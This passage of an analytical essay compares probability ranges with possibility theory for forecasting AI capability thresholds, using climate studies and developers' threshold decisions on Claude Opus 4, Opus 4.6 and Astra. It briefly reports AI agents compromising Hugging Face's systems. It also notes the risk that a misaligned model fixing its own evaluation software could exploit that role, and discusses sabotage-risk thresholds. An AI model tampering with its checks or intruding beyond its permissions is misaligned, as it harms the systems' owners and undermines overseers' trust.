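A forecaster who uses probability ranges could build a p-box on these dates, but the calculation does not supply the p-box's probabilities. Those depend on a judgement about how likely the trend is to continue, for which there is no base rate either.

The trend could also speed up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up AI research at the company. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR reports that much of that evidence had several plausible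 interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning behind the interval.

Some doublings can be harder than others even when the doubling time is steady. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early trend may have come from crossing this easier range.

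Time horizons also leave out much of what a threshold may cover. In one of the tasks requiring judgement in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The trend line does not show how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work of that kind, which a developer with a threshold for automating AI research would need to know.

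### Predicting when an ability will appear in training

Some abilities appear suddenly while a model is training, even though its average error falls smoothly. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) shows that the moment can be predicted in small models for induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. If B followed A earlier in the text, a model with this ability predicts B when A appears again. Before induction appears, the network forms a component that looks back at the previous word or symbol, and Howe used the appearance of this component as an early warning.

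Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting point. Models in which the component formed earlier also acquired induction earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977. This warning typically came 975 steps before induction, about 15% of the training run. The model's average error ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps' notice.

Howe measured how much the delay between the warning and the ability varied in 15 runs, then used this to predict when the ability would appear in the other 15, with intervals typically 300 steps wide. The intervals were meant to contain the true time in 90% of runs and contained it in all 15. Howe then fixed the rule before testing it on new models, where it succeeded in 10 of 10 runs with a wider network and 9 of 10 with a different artificial language.

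Howe does not mention possibility theory, but the intervals are based on comparison with earlier cases, as Martin's calibrated possibilities are. With 15 comparable runs, a forecaster could assign an unusual delay a possibility as low as 1/16, or about 0.06, with a guaranteed error rate as long as the new run resembled the old ones.

The resemblance is easily lost. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, made the delay about 2.3 times as long. Howe then found that the ability appeared after roughly 1.19 times as many steps as the warning. A rule based on this ratio passed a blind test on five runs at another learning rate. Howe also used an artificial language in which the warning component was useful for its own sake, and trained 10 models on it that could not acquire induction. The original warning went off in all 10. Requiring the model's behaviour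 to improve slightly at the same time removed these false alarms.

Howe says explicitly that the work does not show the method would work for frontier models. The work covers one ability in small models, and the method depends on knowing which component comes first, which nobody knows for most dangerous capabilities. A developer also trains a frontier model only once, so it has no comparable runs for measuring the delay and no runs in which the capability cannot appear, which it would need to check for false alarms. For now, the method shows that researchers can produce a base rate for emergence where training is cheap enough to repeat.

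### What a different form of forecast would have changed

Suppose one of the virology respondents had a median date of 2032 and gave 2025 a probability of 3%. With the losses from the safeguards example, 8 for acting and 100 for an unprotected crossing, a developer relying on that number would have waited. Now suppose the institute had asked instead whether the respondent could rule out 2025, and the respondent had given it a possibility of 0.3. The upper expected loss from waiting would have been 30, and a cautious developer would have bought the safeguards. A probability range of 0% to 30% would have had the same effect. (These figures are hypothetical, and the institute did not ask for degrees of possibility.)

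The benefit in this example comes from the question, not the theory behind it. People who are asked whether they can rule out an early crossing look for reasons it might happen, while people who are asked for a median date focus on the middle of the distribution.

The answer might have been lower than 0.3. The radiologists in Raufaste's first experiment gave both a certainty and a possibility, and on average the two were only 7 points apart. They were judging images in front of them, which is easier than dating an event years away, but their answers suggest that experts who are free to give a wide range may still give a narrow one.

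Widening a forecast also leaves its centre in place. If the respondent's possibility distribution gave 2032 a degree of 1 and every date up to 2030 at most 0.3, then "after 2030" had a necessity of 0.7. The respondent would have allowed for 2025 but still been fairly certain of something false. They could have avoided this only by making 2025 fully possible, and the work on scoring showed that someone who makes every date fully possible can never be wrong.

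Cotra's forecast is a better model for future surveys because it gives percentiles on both sides, so a result of either 10 hours or 80 hours would have counted against it. It can also be converted into a possibility measure or a probability range. Cotra gave 60% to the interval from 15 to 40 hours, so by Dubois and Prade's rule the possibility distribution has degree 1 inside the interval and 0.4 outside it. Cotra did not make this conversion, and it loses the median of 24 hours and the equal split between the two tails, so a survey should keep the original percentiles as well.

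For the virology question, the institute compared AI with the virologists after collecting the forecasts. Testing the best available models first and showing respondents the scores would have been simpler than any of these changes and would probably have helped more, because respondents would have known how far AI still had to go.

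## Both methods in climate and environmental risk analysis

Climate scientists also have to judge thresholds without a record of past crossings. Warming may push part of the climate past a tipping point, where a small further change has a disproportionate effect, such as the eventual loss of the Greenland ice sheet. Some researchers have described this kind of uncertainty with probability ranges and others with possibility theory.

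### Probability ranges for tipping points

Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, questioned 52 experts between October 2005 and April 2006. They reported results for five events: a shutdown of the main Atlantic circulation, melting of the Greenland ice sheet, disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions. Each event had a written definition. Dieback, for example, meant that at least half of the rainforest's current area became seasonal forest, savannah or grassland.

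The experts judged the probability of *triggering* each event, meaning that the change had begun or become inevitable, because an ice sheet may take many centuries to melt. Kriegler and colleagues note that triggering can be hard to observe. It can similarly be hard to tell whether an existing AI model has crossed a threshold. The experts answered separately for three warming scenarios to 2200: less than 2 °C above the level of 2000, 2–4 °C, and more than 4 °C.

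An interactive questionnaire took each expert through three steps:

1. Say whether triggering the event or not triggering it is more probable.
2. Reject the verbal labels, such as "likely", that do not fit your belief.
3. Give cautious lower and upper bounds on the probability.

The questionnaire asked experts which probabilities they could exclude before it asked for any numbers. It checked their answers for consistency, and they could revise them after seeing the compiled results. Nine of the 52 experts declined to give any probabilities, which left 43. A third of the resulting ranges covered at least half the scale from 0 to 1. Raufaste's radiologists had given much narrower ranges, so experts do give wide ranges when the subject and the questions call for them.

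Asking about a disaster may lead people to give it some probability. Kriegler and colleagues argue that ranges reduce this bias, because an expert can express concern with the upper bound and doubt with a lower bound of zero. The experts gave a lower bound of zero in 71% of cases for low warming, 33% for medium and 10% for high. Kriegler and colleagues did not use possibility theory. A possibility measure can record only ranges that start at 0 or end at 1, so it could have recorded most of the answers about low warming. For high warming, it could have recorded only the few that started at 0 and any that ended at 1.

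For each event, Kriegler and colleagues averaged the lower bounds and the upper bounds given by the experts who knew most about it. They doubted that every expert deserved equal weight, so they also let the weights vary and kept the lowest and highest averages. Suppose four experts give lower bounds of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the average is 0.25. If each weight can range from zero to double its equal share, the lowest possible average is 0.05, with all the weight split evenly between the two lowest answers.

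The experts also estimated how much triggering one event would raise or lower the probability of another. From all this, Kriegler and colleagues calculated a lower bound on the probability of triggering at least one of the five events:

| Warming above the level of 2000 | Equal weights | Weights from zero to double |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 °C | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2–4 °C | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| More than 4 °C | 0.69 | 0.56 |

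Their headline lower bounds are the more cautious 0.16 and 0.56. The upper bounds were close to 1 in all cases but one, so policymakers learned only a minimum probability. That minimum was still useful, because one economic assessment had given a catastrophic loss of output a probability of only 1.2% at 2.5 °C of warming. However, Kriegler and colleagues warn that nobody knows how large the economic losses from their five events would be.

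The result has two weaknesses. Experts volunteered for the study, so those who worried most about tipping points may have been more likely to take part. Averaging also hides disagreement, and the experts split into two groups on El Niño at high warming.

Basili and Crudu (2021), in *Catastrophic Forecasts for Higher Temperature Changes*, combined the ranges by a different rule and also found fairly large probabilities. Lam and Majszak (2022) observe that papers on tipping points often rely on the same few expert surveys, including the one that produced these ranges.

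More recent work can replace the ranges with a single number. *Achieving net zero greenhouse gas emissions critical to limit climate tipping risks* runs a simple model with 11,000 parameter combinations for each temperature path, and defines tipping risk as the percentage of runs in which at least one of four systems tips. Such a percentage depends on how the modellers choose the parameters. *Towards the incorporation of tipping elements in global climate risk management*, for example, reports that the probability of passing a threshold changed when a uniform distribution replaced the one assumed for the threshold's location, and nobody knows the true distribution.

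### A possibility distribution for sea level

In 2013, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, projected a "likely" sea-level rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres above the 1986–2005 average by 2100 under high emissions. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%. *Bounding probabilistic sea-level projections within the framework of the possibility theory* (Le Cozannet, Manceau and Rohmer, 2017) converts this projection into a possibility distribution, which assigns degree 1 to any rise within the likely range and about 0.33 to any other physically possible rise.

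Le Cozannet and colleagues then needed physical limits on sea-level rise. They set the minimum at 0.15 metres, which they said would result if the current rate of rise continued. A later *Corrigendum to the minimum bounds for future sea-level rise* states that 0.15 metres would in fact require a return to the slower rates of the 20th century, though this does not affect the conclusions. For the maximum, published studies supported 1.5, 2 or 5 metres, depending mainly on how fast the Antarctic ice might collapse. They built one distribution for each maximum and averaged the three with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The 5-metre maximum got the lowest weight because the fewest experts agreed with it.

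The resulting bounds are much wider than the spread of earlier studies, each of which had fitted a single probability distribution to the IPCC's projections:

| Rise by 2100 of more than | Earlier probability studies | Possibility distribution | The same, with weights of 0.8, 0.19 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 85–97% | 67–100% | 67–100% |
| 1 m | 3.1–18% | 0–33% | 0–33% |
| 1.5 m | 0–1.3% | 0–17% | 0–6.6% |
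| 2 m | 0–0.26% | 0–3.3% | 0–0.33% |
| 3 m | 0–0.03% | 0–3.3% | 0–0.33% |

Le Cozannet and colleagues conclude that earlier studies explored only the lower part of what the IPCC's statement allows, and they suspect scientists of censoring themselves. The figures for 1 metre show how a study can miss the upper part. The likely range leaves out about a third of the probability. An analyst who splits that third evenly between outcomes below and above the range gets about 17% for a rise above it, but the IPCC's statement allows up to the full third.

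The figures for 2 metres are less solid. Only the distribution with the 5-metre maximum allows a rise of more than 2 metres. It gives that rise a possibility of 0.33 and has a weight of 0.1, so the combined possibility is about 0.033, or 3.3%. Reducing the weight to 0.01 would make it ten times smaller. Other fusion rules would change it even more, since taking the minimum of the three distributions makes such a rise impossible and taking the maximum gives it a possibility of 0.33. The 3.3% therefore mostly reflects how much weight the researchers gave to one disputed group of studies. They acknowledge that the weights are subjective and suggest asking experts for better ones.

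Suppose a coastal planner wants a sea wall with at most a 1% chance of being too low for the sea level in 2100. According to the earlier studies, a wall built for 2 metres is high enough. Under the possibility distribution, the planner has to build for 5 metres, because every height from 2 to 5 metres has the same 3.3% upper probability of being exceeded. With the alternative weights, 2 metres is enough again. The planner might do better to build for 2 metres and leave room to raise the wall.

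Le Cozannet and colleagues recommend that planners adjust the global figures for regional sea level and for rising or sinking land, then combine them with storm frequency. *Addressing ambiguity in probabilistic assessments of future coastal flooding using possibility distributions* (Rohmer, Le Cozannet and Manceau, 2019) found that the planner's attitude to risk strongly affects which uncertainties matter most.

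The IPCC's next major assessment, in 2021, did not adopt possibility distributions, but it used probability boxes to combine projections from different methods. It treated rapid ice-sheet collapse separately and said that a sea-level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions. This warns readers of the risk without assigning it a probability that depends on disputed weights.

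### Degrees of possibility for scenarios

An earlier IPCC report had projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100 from a set of emissions scenarios, without saying how probable any of them was. Critics objected that readers would pick scenarios arbitrarily or assume that all were equally probable. The scenarios' defenders replied that no accepted method existed for assigning probabilities a century ahead. *Scenarios, probability and possible futures* (Ha-Duong, 2006) proposed degrees of possibility as a compromise. A detailed story about the next hundred years is almost certain to be wrong in some respect, so its necessity is zero and only an upper bound on its probability is needed, which a possibility measure can supply.

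Ha-Duong also advises analysts to include at least one fully possible scenario, so that the set is credible. The others should be as extreme as they can be without ruling out equal probabilities, since many readers will assume equal probabilities anyway. With three scenarios, each extreme should have a possibility of about 1/3, and with four, about 1/4.

However, the max rule makes this advice inconsistent. Suppose a low, a middle and a high scenario have possibilities of 1/3, 1 and 1/3. The possibility of "low or high" is then also 1/3, but equal probabilities would give it a probability of 2/3. If these are the only outcomes, the middle scenario must have a probability of at least 2/3, the opposite of what Ha-Duong intended. Giving both extremes a possibility of 2/3 would permit equal probabilities. The 1/3 rule does work if the figures are three separate upper probabilities, so probability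 ranges suit this case better than a single possibility distribution.

Ha-Duong left it to later work to give the 5.8 °C scenario a degree of possibility. He concedes that ordinary probabilities make it easier to calculate the best decision, and that people tend to focus on numbers and ignore the story behind them.

### Possibility forecasts of ozone

In Utah's Uinta Basin, snow and still air in winter can trap pollution from oil and gas operations and produce unhealthy levels of ozone. Lawson (2024), in *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability*, describes forecasts from Clyfar, a system that applies experts' rules of thumb. One rule is that if the wind is calm and the snow is deep, ozone will be elevated. A wind of 1.6 metres per second counts as calm to degree 0.77, and 9.3 centimetres of snow counts as deep to degree 0.38. The system takes the smaller number, so elevated ozone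 has a possibility of 0.38, which Lawson calls "somewhat possible".

This 0.38 measures how well 9.3 centimetres fits the word "deep". It is not clear why it should also be an upper bound on the probability of elevated ozone, as Lawson's account of possibility requires. If the experts had defined "deep" differently, the same weather could have given a different figure.

Lawson also departs from Dubois and Prade by allowing every outcome to have a degree below 1 and assigning the shortfall to an extra category called "unsure". If no rule applies strongly, all the ozone levels get low degrees and "unsure" gets a high one, so a reader who overlooks "unsure" could mistake a lack of knowledge for safety. Under Dubois and Prade's convention, ignorance instead gives every outcome a degree of 1. Anyone who publishes degrees of possibility for AI thresholds should say which convention they use.

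The basin is also an easier case than a capability threshold. *A Preliminary Fuzzy Inference System for Predicting Atmospheric Ozone* (2024), by Lawson and Seth Lyman, says experts understand the ozone problem well and have archives of observations. Utah State University's *Quantitative Winter Ozone Forecasts* reports that Clyfar is outperforming the university's past efforts and that its forecasts appear on a public website.

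In 2024, Lawson had no established way to evaluate possibility forecasts. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (Lawson, 2026) offers a scorecard of five numbers and demonstrates it on 800 days of synthetic storm forecasts with six categories of severity. One of the numbers, the support margin, is the possibility of the category that occurred minus the average possibility of all six, after the possibilities are rescaled so that the highest is 1. If the moderate category occurs, a confident forecast of moderate risk scores 0.78 and a confident forecast of no storms scores −0.20.

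Lawson leaves open whether the scorecard as a whole rewards honesty. The support margin alone does not. If a forecaster gives category c a probability p(c), the expected margin is

the sum over all categories of (p(c) − 1/6) × π(c).

A forecaster maximises this score by giving degree 1 to every category with a probability above 1/6 and degree 0 to every category below. A forecaster who gives a severe storm a 10% chance therefore scores best by reporting it as impossible. In Lawson's own test, replacing zeros with a small positive degree lowers the overall score, because correct forecasts far outnumber bad misses. For a dangerous capability, the rare miss matters most, so nobody should judge forecasters by this score alone.

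### Variability and ignorance in one calculation

Some risks involve both randomness and ignorance. If a well is contaminated, the amount of water each person drinks varies, while the level of contamination is fixed but not known exactly. Le Cozannet and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Cédric Baudrit, Dominique Guyonnet and Didier Dubois that treats variability and imprecision jointly in groundwater contamination. The general idea is to use probability for quantities that vary and possibility for those that are unknown.

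As an invented example, suppose half the residents drink 1 litre a day from a well and the other half drink 3 litres. The safe limit is 25 micrograms of a pollutant a day. An expert is certain that each litre contains 5 to 40 micrograms and at least 80% sure that it contains 10 to 20. The possibility distribution assigns degree 1 to values from 10 to 20 and 0.2 to the rest of the range from 5 to 40.

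- People who drink 1 litre exceed the limit if the concentration is above 25. This has [N, Π] = [0, 0.2].
- People who drink 3 litres exceed it if the concentration is above about 8.3. This has [N, Π] = [0.8, 1].

Averaging over the two halves gives a probability of 40% to 60% that a randomly chosen resident exceeds the limit. The result is a belief function, not a possibility measure. More measurements of the well would narrow the range, but a better survey of drinking habits would not, because the example treats those habits as known.

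The same approach could suit a trial of AI assistance, although no developer is known to have used it. A trial can measure how much novices differ in skill. Uncertainty about whether its tasks resemble a real attempt to make a weapon comes from ignorance, and testing more novices would not resolve it.

### What carries over to AI thresholds

| Case | Where the numbers came from | What a decision-maker received |
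|---|---|---|
| Tipping points (Kriegler and colleagues) | Lower and upper probabilities from 43 experts | A lower bound on triggering at least one event |
| Sea level (Le Cozannet and colleagues) | The IPCC's likely range, published maximums and the researchers' own weights | Lower and upper probabilities of exceeding each level |
| Scenarios (Ha-Duong) | No survey of experts | Advice on choosing and grading scenarios |
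| Ozone (Lawson) | Experts' rules and weather data | A degree for each ozone level, and one for "unsure" |

None of these researchers asked the same experts for both ranges and degrees of possibility. The sea-level study comes closest to a direct comparison. It sets possibility bounds beside probability distributions based on the same IPCC report, but those are single distributions rather than ranges stated by an expert. If Le Cozannet and colleagues had instead started with every probability distribution that fits the likely range and a maximum of 5 metres, they would have got the same bounds as from the possibility distribution with that maximum. The two methods differ only when there is further evidence that one of them cannot express, such as a reason to think that a rise above 1 metre has *at least* a 10% chance.

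The tipping-point questionnaire would be the easiest part to reuse. Its experts answered for a given amount of warming, so they did not have to predict emissions. AI experts could likewise give lower and upper probabilities that a model will cross a biological threshold, assuming that AI time horizons have reached 167 hours. This would keep their uncertainty about the pace of progress separate from their uncertainty about what a model with that time horizon could do.

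Le Cozannet and colleagues could give a 6-metre rise in sea level by 2100 a possibility of 0 because the physics of ice and oceans limits how fast the sea can rise. Even so, the published maximums differed by a factor of more than three, and the IPCC had declined to name one. No comparable theory limits how much AI capabilities can improve in a year, so a forecaster who gives an early threshold crossing a possibility of 0 relies on a trend or on judgement, and the resulting upper bounds are only as reliable as that trend or judgement.

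Climate scientists can also study the distant past. Kriegler and colleagues mention new evidence about the size of the Greenland ice sheet during the last warm period between ice ages, which might have changed some answers about low warming. AI has no such history, but its forecasters get feedback sooner. Within months, the dates in the virology forecasts turned out to be too late, whereas the tipping-point scenarios run to 2200.

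## How AI developers decide whether a threshold has been crossed

A developer with a strong new model has to decide fairly quickly whether it has crossed a threshold, whereas a forecast of the first crossing can stay open for years. Anthropic faced this decision with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and OpenAI faced it with Astra in August and September 2026. Neither company uses possibility theory, but a reader can translate their statements into rough pairs (Π, N), where Π is the degree of possibility, and N the degree of necessity, that the model has crossed the threshold.

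In its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of test. A rule-out test is meant to show that a model is below a threshold. If the model misses a target score, the company concludes that it lacks the capability. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold. It has a higher bar and is much harder to run, because it typically involves a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests are rule-out tests.

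Failing a rule-out test lowers Π, and passing a rule-in test raises N. A model that passes the rule-out tests but has not passed a rule-in test has a high Π and a low N.

### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

A model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model needed stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's policy also required these safeguards if the company had not yet determined that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. To avoid them, Anthropic had to show that Π was low, regardless of whether N was high.

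In the most direct test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
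| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Under Anthropic's threat analysis, an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, below both levels, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold.

This was reasonable with so few participants. If the ± figures are standard deviations and each group had nine people, an approximate 95% interval for the uplift runs from 1.8 to 3.6, which includes 2.8. If they are standard errors, it runs from 0.8 to 7.6, which includes both 2.8 and 5.

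The trial could not have shown that the threshold had been crossed. The control group scored 25%, so even a score of 100% would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic's alternative threshold was a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means the difference between the two scores, it could not have been met either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75.

Other evidence was mixed. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted towards ruling the threshold out, a score above 80% counted towards ruling it in, and a score in between meant more evaluation was needed. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Deloitte's experts thought the model substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but it made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

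A single possibility measure cannot record both kinds of evidence, because it cannot combine an N above 0, based on the 83%, with a Π below 1, based on the critical errors. A probability range, such as 20% to 70%, could reflect both.

Anthropic was also unsure how uplift in a written exercise translates into real-world uplift. Ho and Berg (2025) examined the same question for developers' tests in general in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The later laboratory trial with 153 novices did not establish any uplift, which suggests that the doubt was justified.

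Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution and kept testing whether the model needed them. It explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that the closer models get to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine their status, and that it might return to the weaker safeguards. It also wanted to practise with the new safeguards before they became necessary. This reduced the downside of acting early, because the practice would be useful whether or not Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

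### Claude Opus 4.6: a rule-out that depended on judgement

The next difficult case was a threshold for AI research, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 concludes that the model had not crossed it. Anthropic had planned to rule out a crossing if a model scored below certain benchmark levels, but Opus 4.6 had roughly reached those levels, so the conclusion depended mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees.

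None of the 16 thought Opus 4.6 could fully automate such a job with the software tools available then or soon afterwards. Some thought it already could with powerful enough tools. In one automated test, an experimental set of tools more than doubled the model's performance, which gave this view some support.

If Anthropic had chosen the sixteen people at random, their unanimous "no" would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of all staff saying "yes". A larger survey would have measured staff opinion more precisely, but that opinion could still be wrong.

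The finding that Opus 4.6 "does not cross" the threshold suggests a low Π for crossing. Yet Anthropic warned that it was becoming harder to rule out a crossing, and it prepared as if the model might have crossed. A crossing would have required ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals to an acceptable level. Anthropic had promised to write a sabotage risk report to that standard for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, so that its compliance would not depend on a subjective judgement. Anthropic (2026) published the Opus 4.6 report on 10 February, after which an error in the finding would have mattered much less.

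In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR reviewed the argument and thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

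METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated a key field. In an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR still found the support inadequate. Anthropic and METR therefore agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed about whether Anthropic had shown it, a disagreement that neither a probability nor a pair (Π, N) would reveal.

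### Arguments and ratings in words

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* the same month. In version 3.0 (2026), it concedes that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers across the industry provide strong arguments that their systems are safe, in place of fixed safety levels. Anthropic does not commit to following these recommendations if its competitors do not.

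The research threshold also changed, and a model now crosses it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. In April, Anthropic clarified that this means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not researchers' productivity. In May, it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A probability or degree of possibility that a model crosses a threshold applies only to the threshold's wording at the time of the estimate.

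Another threshold in the new policy is defined in terms of possibility. It covers AI systems with so much access and autonomy that it is "plausible" they could carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. A developer can conclude that a system has crossed this threshold just by showing that such sabotage is possible enough. Anthropic does not define how plausible it has to be.

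The policy also introduced regular Risk Reports. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rates four risks in words:

| Risk | Rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automated research | Very low |
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

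These ratings form an ordered scale, like the lists of words that ordinal possibility theory permits. The last rating also separates the size of the risk from Anthropic's uncertainty about it.

In the second report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's arguments pointed to "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. The two ratings alone therefore don't show whether the models had become more dangerous or Anthropic had become less sure.

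The August report also addressed the research threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, though the company did not yet believe AI had doubled its speed. Mowshowitz adds that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 54.8% for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview.

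Mowshowitz no longer takes capability thresholds literally. If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, he expects the developer would change the wording or find another way to ignore the crossing. He also expects a developer to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically had not. If he is right, anyone forecasting an official finding also has to forecast how the developer will word its policy.

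### Astra: from "cannot rule out" to a finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches this threshold if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help.
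- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments. It tightened security, monitored all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unreported flaws. In separate expert assessments, it escaped from a well-protected browser to run commands on the host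 computer, and it gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

These demonstrations are stronger evidence than a high test score because a single working attack proves that the model can carry out that attack. Failed attempts, however many, would not prove that it can't. But the threshold requires success against *many* critical systems, and the demonstrations involved only a few. OpenAI still had to judge whether the model's abilities extended to others, so N was high but not 1.

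A crossing is easier to establish and harder to rule out than it would be with a single condition, because OpenAI could establish it by showing that either condition is met but would have to exclude both to rule it out. The browser and operating-system attacks mainly support the first condition. Under the max rule, the possibility of a crossing is the higher of the two conditions' possibilities, and its necessity is at least the higher of their necessities.

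OpenAI also paused training for reasons other than the threshold. It had stopped some training for two weeks after its AI agents, though not Astra, compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place and four days before it announced that Astra had crossed the threshold. It released Astra on 3 September, together with its *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI's decisions also depended on how well its safeguards worked, so it was lifting restrictions just as N became high.

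### The determinations as pairs

| Determination | Finding | Possibility Π | Necessity N | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out a crossing | High | Low | Higher safeguards as a precaution |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Not crossed, but harder to rule out | Fairly low | 0 | A sabotage risk report to the standard for a crossing |
| Astra, 7 August 2026 | Could not rule out a crossing | High | Low | Tighter security, some work paused |
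| Astra, 1 September 2026 | Crossed | 1 | High | Stronger safeguards before release |

The pairs describe Astra's case well. A crossing was already highly possible on 7 August, and later evidence mainly raised its necessity. A single probability might have risen from 50% to 95%, but readers could not have told from it that the 50% was based on only a few days of testing.

Probability ranges describe the change equally well. A range of 10% to 90% could have become 90% to 100%, with the lower end moving most. The advantage comes from answering two questions separately, whichever theory is used.

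With both Opus 4 and Astra, the developer acted while N was still low, as a cautious decision rule would recommend. The public learned more about Astra from the later finding, but OpenAI had begun tightening its security before that finding.

### What "cannot rule out" leaves open

Neither company has published a level of Π below which it would consider a crossing ruled out. Anthropic published marks for some individual tests, but a result of 2.53, below the acceptable mark of 2.8, still did not rule out a crossing. In the earlier safeguards example, a cautious developer's cut-off would be an upper probability of 8%. A real developer could publish such a cut-off even if it kept its test results secret.

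The phrase also becomes less informative as tests saturate, meaning that models reach the top scores or pass the marks. Anthropic set its mark on the Virology Capabilities Test at the average expert score of 22.1%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already reached that score, although Anthropic had judged the model sufficiently far below the weapons threshold. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber tests.

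Suppose every model above a threshold passes a rule-out test. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model has crossed the threshold by 10 (1/0.1) if 10% of models below the threshold also pass, but by only about 1.1 (1/0.9) if 90% do. In both cases the developer can truthfully report that the test did not rule out a crossing, so readers need to know how often models below the threshold pass.

"Cannot rule out" was still informative about Astra in August, because it distinguished Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had assessed as below Critical. It will be less informative about later models if they all pass the same tests. Developers can write harder tests, but they may have less and less time to check them. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 itself to fix the software that evaluated it, and acknowledged that a misaligned model could exploit that role.

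The phrase also doesn't rank risks. A developer that can rule out neither a biological nor a cyber threshold crossing still has to decide which safeguards to build first. Published degrees of possibility, upper probabilities, or the ordered words in Anthropic's Risk Reports would help, but the developer would also need to compare the harm each crossing could cause.

A developer can commit to safeguards without asserting that a model has crossed a threshold. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it would "treat" the model as having capabilities relevant to known types of chemical and biological weapons.

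### Thresholds based on expected harm

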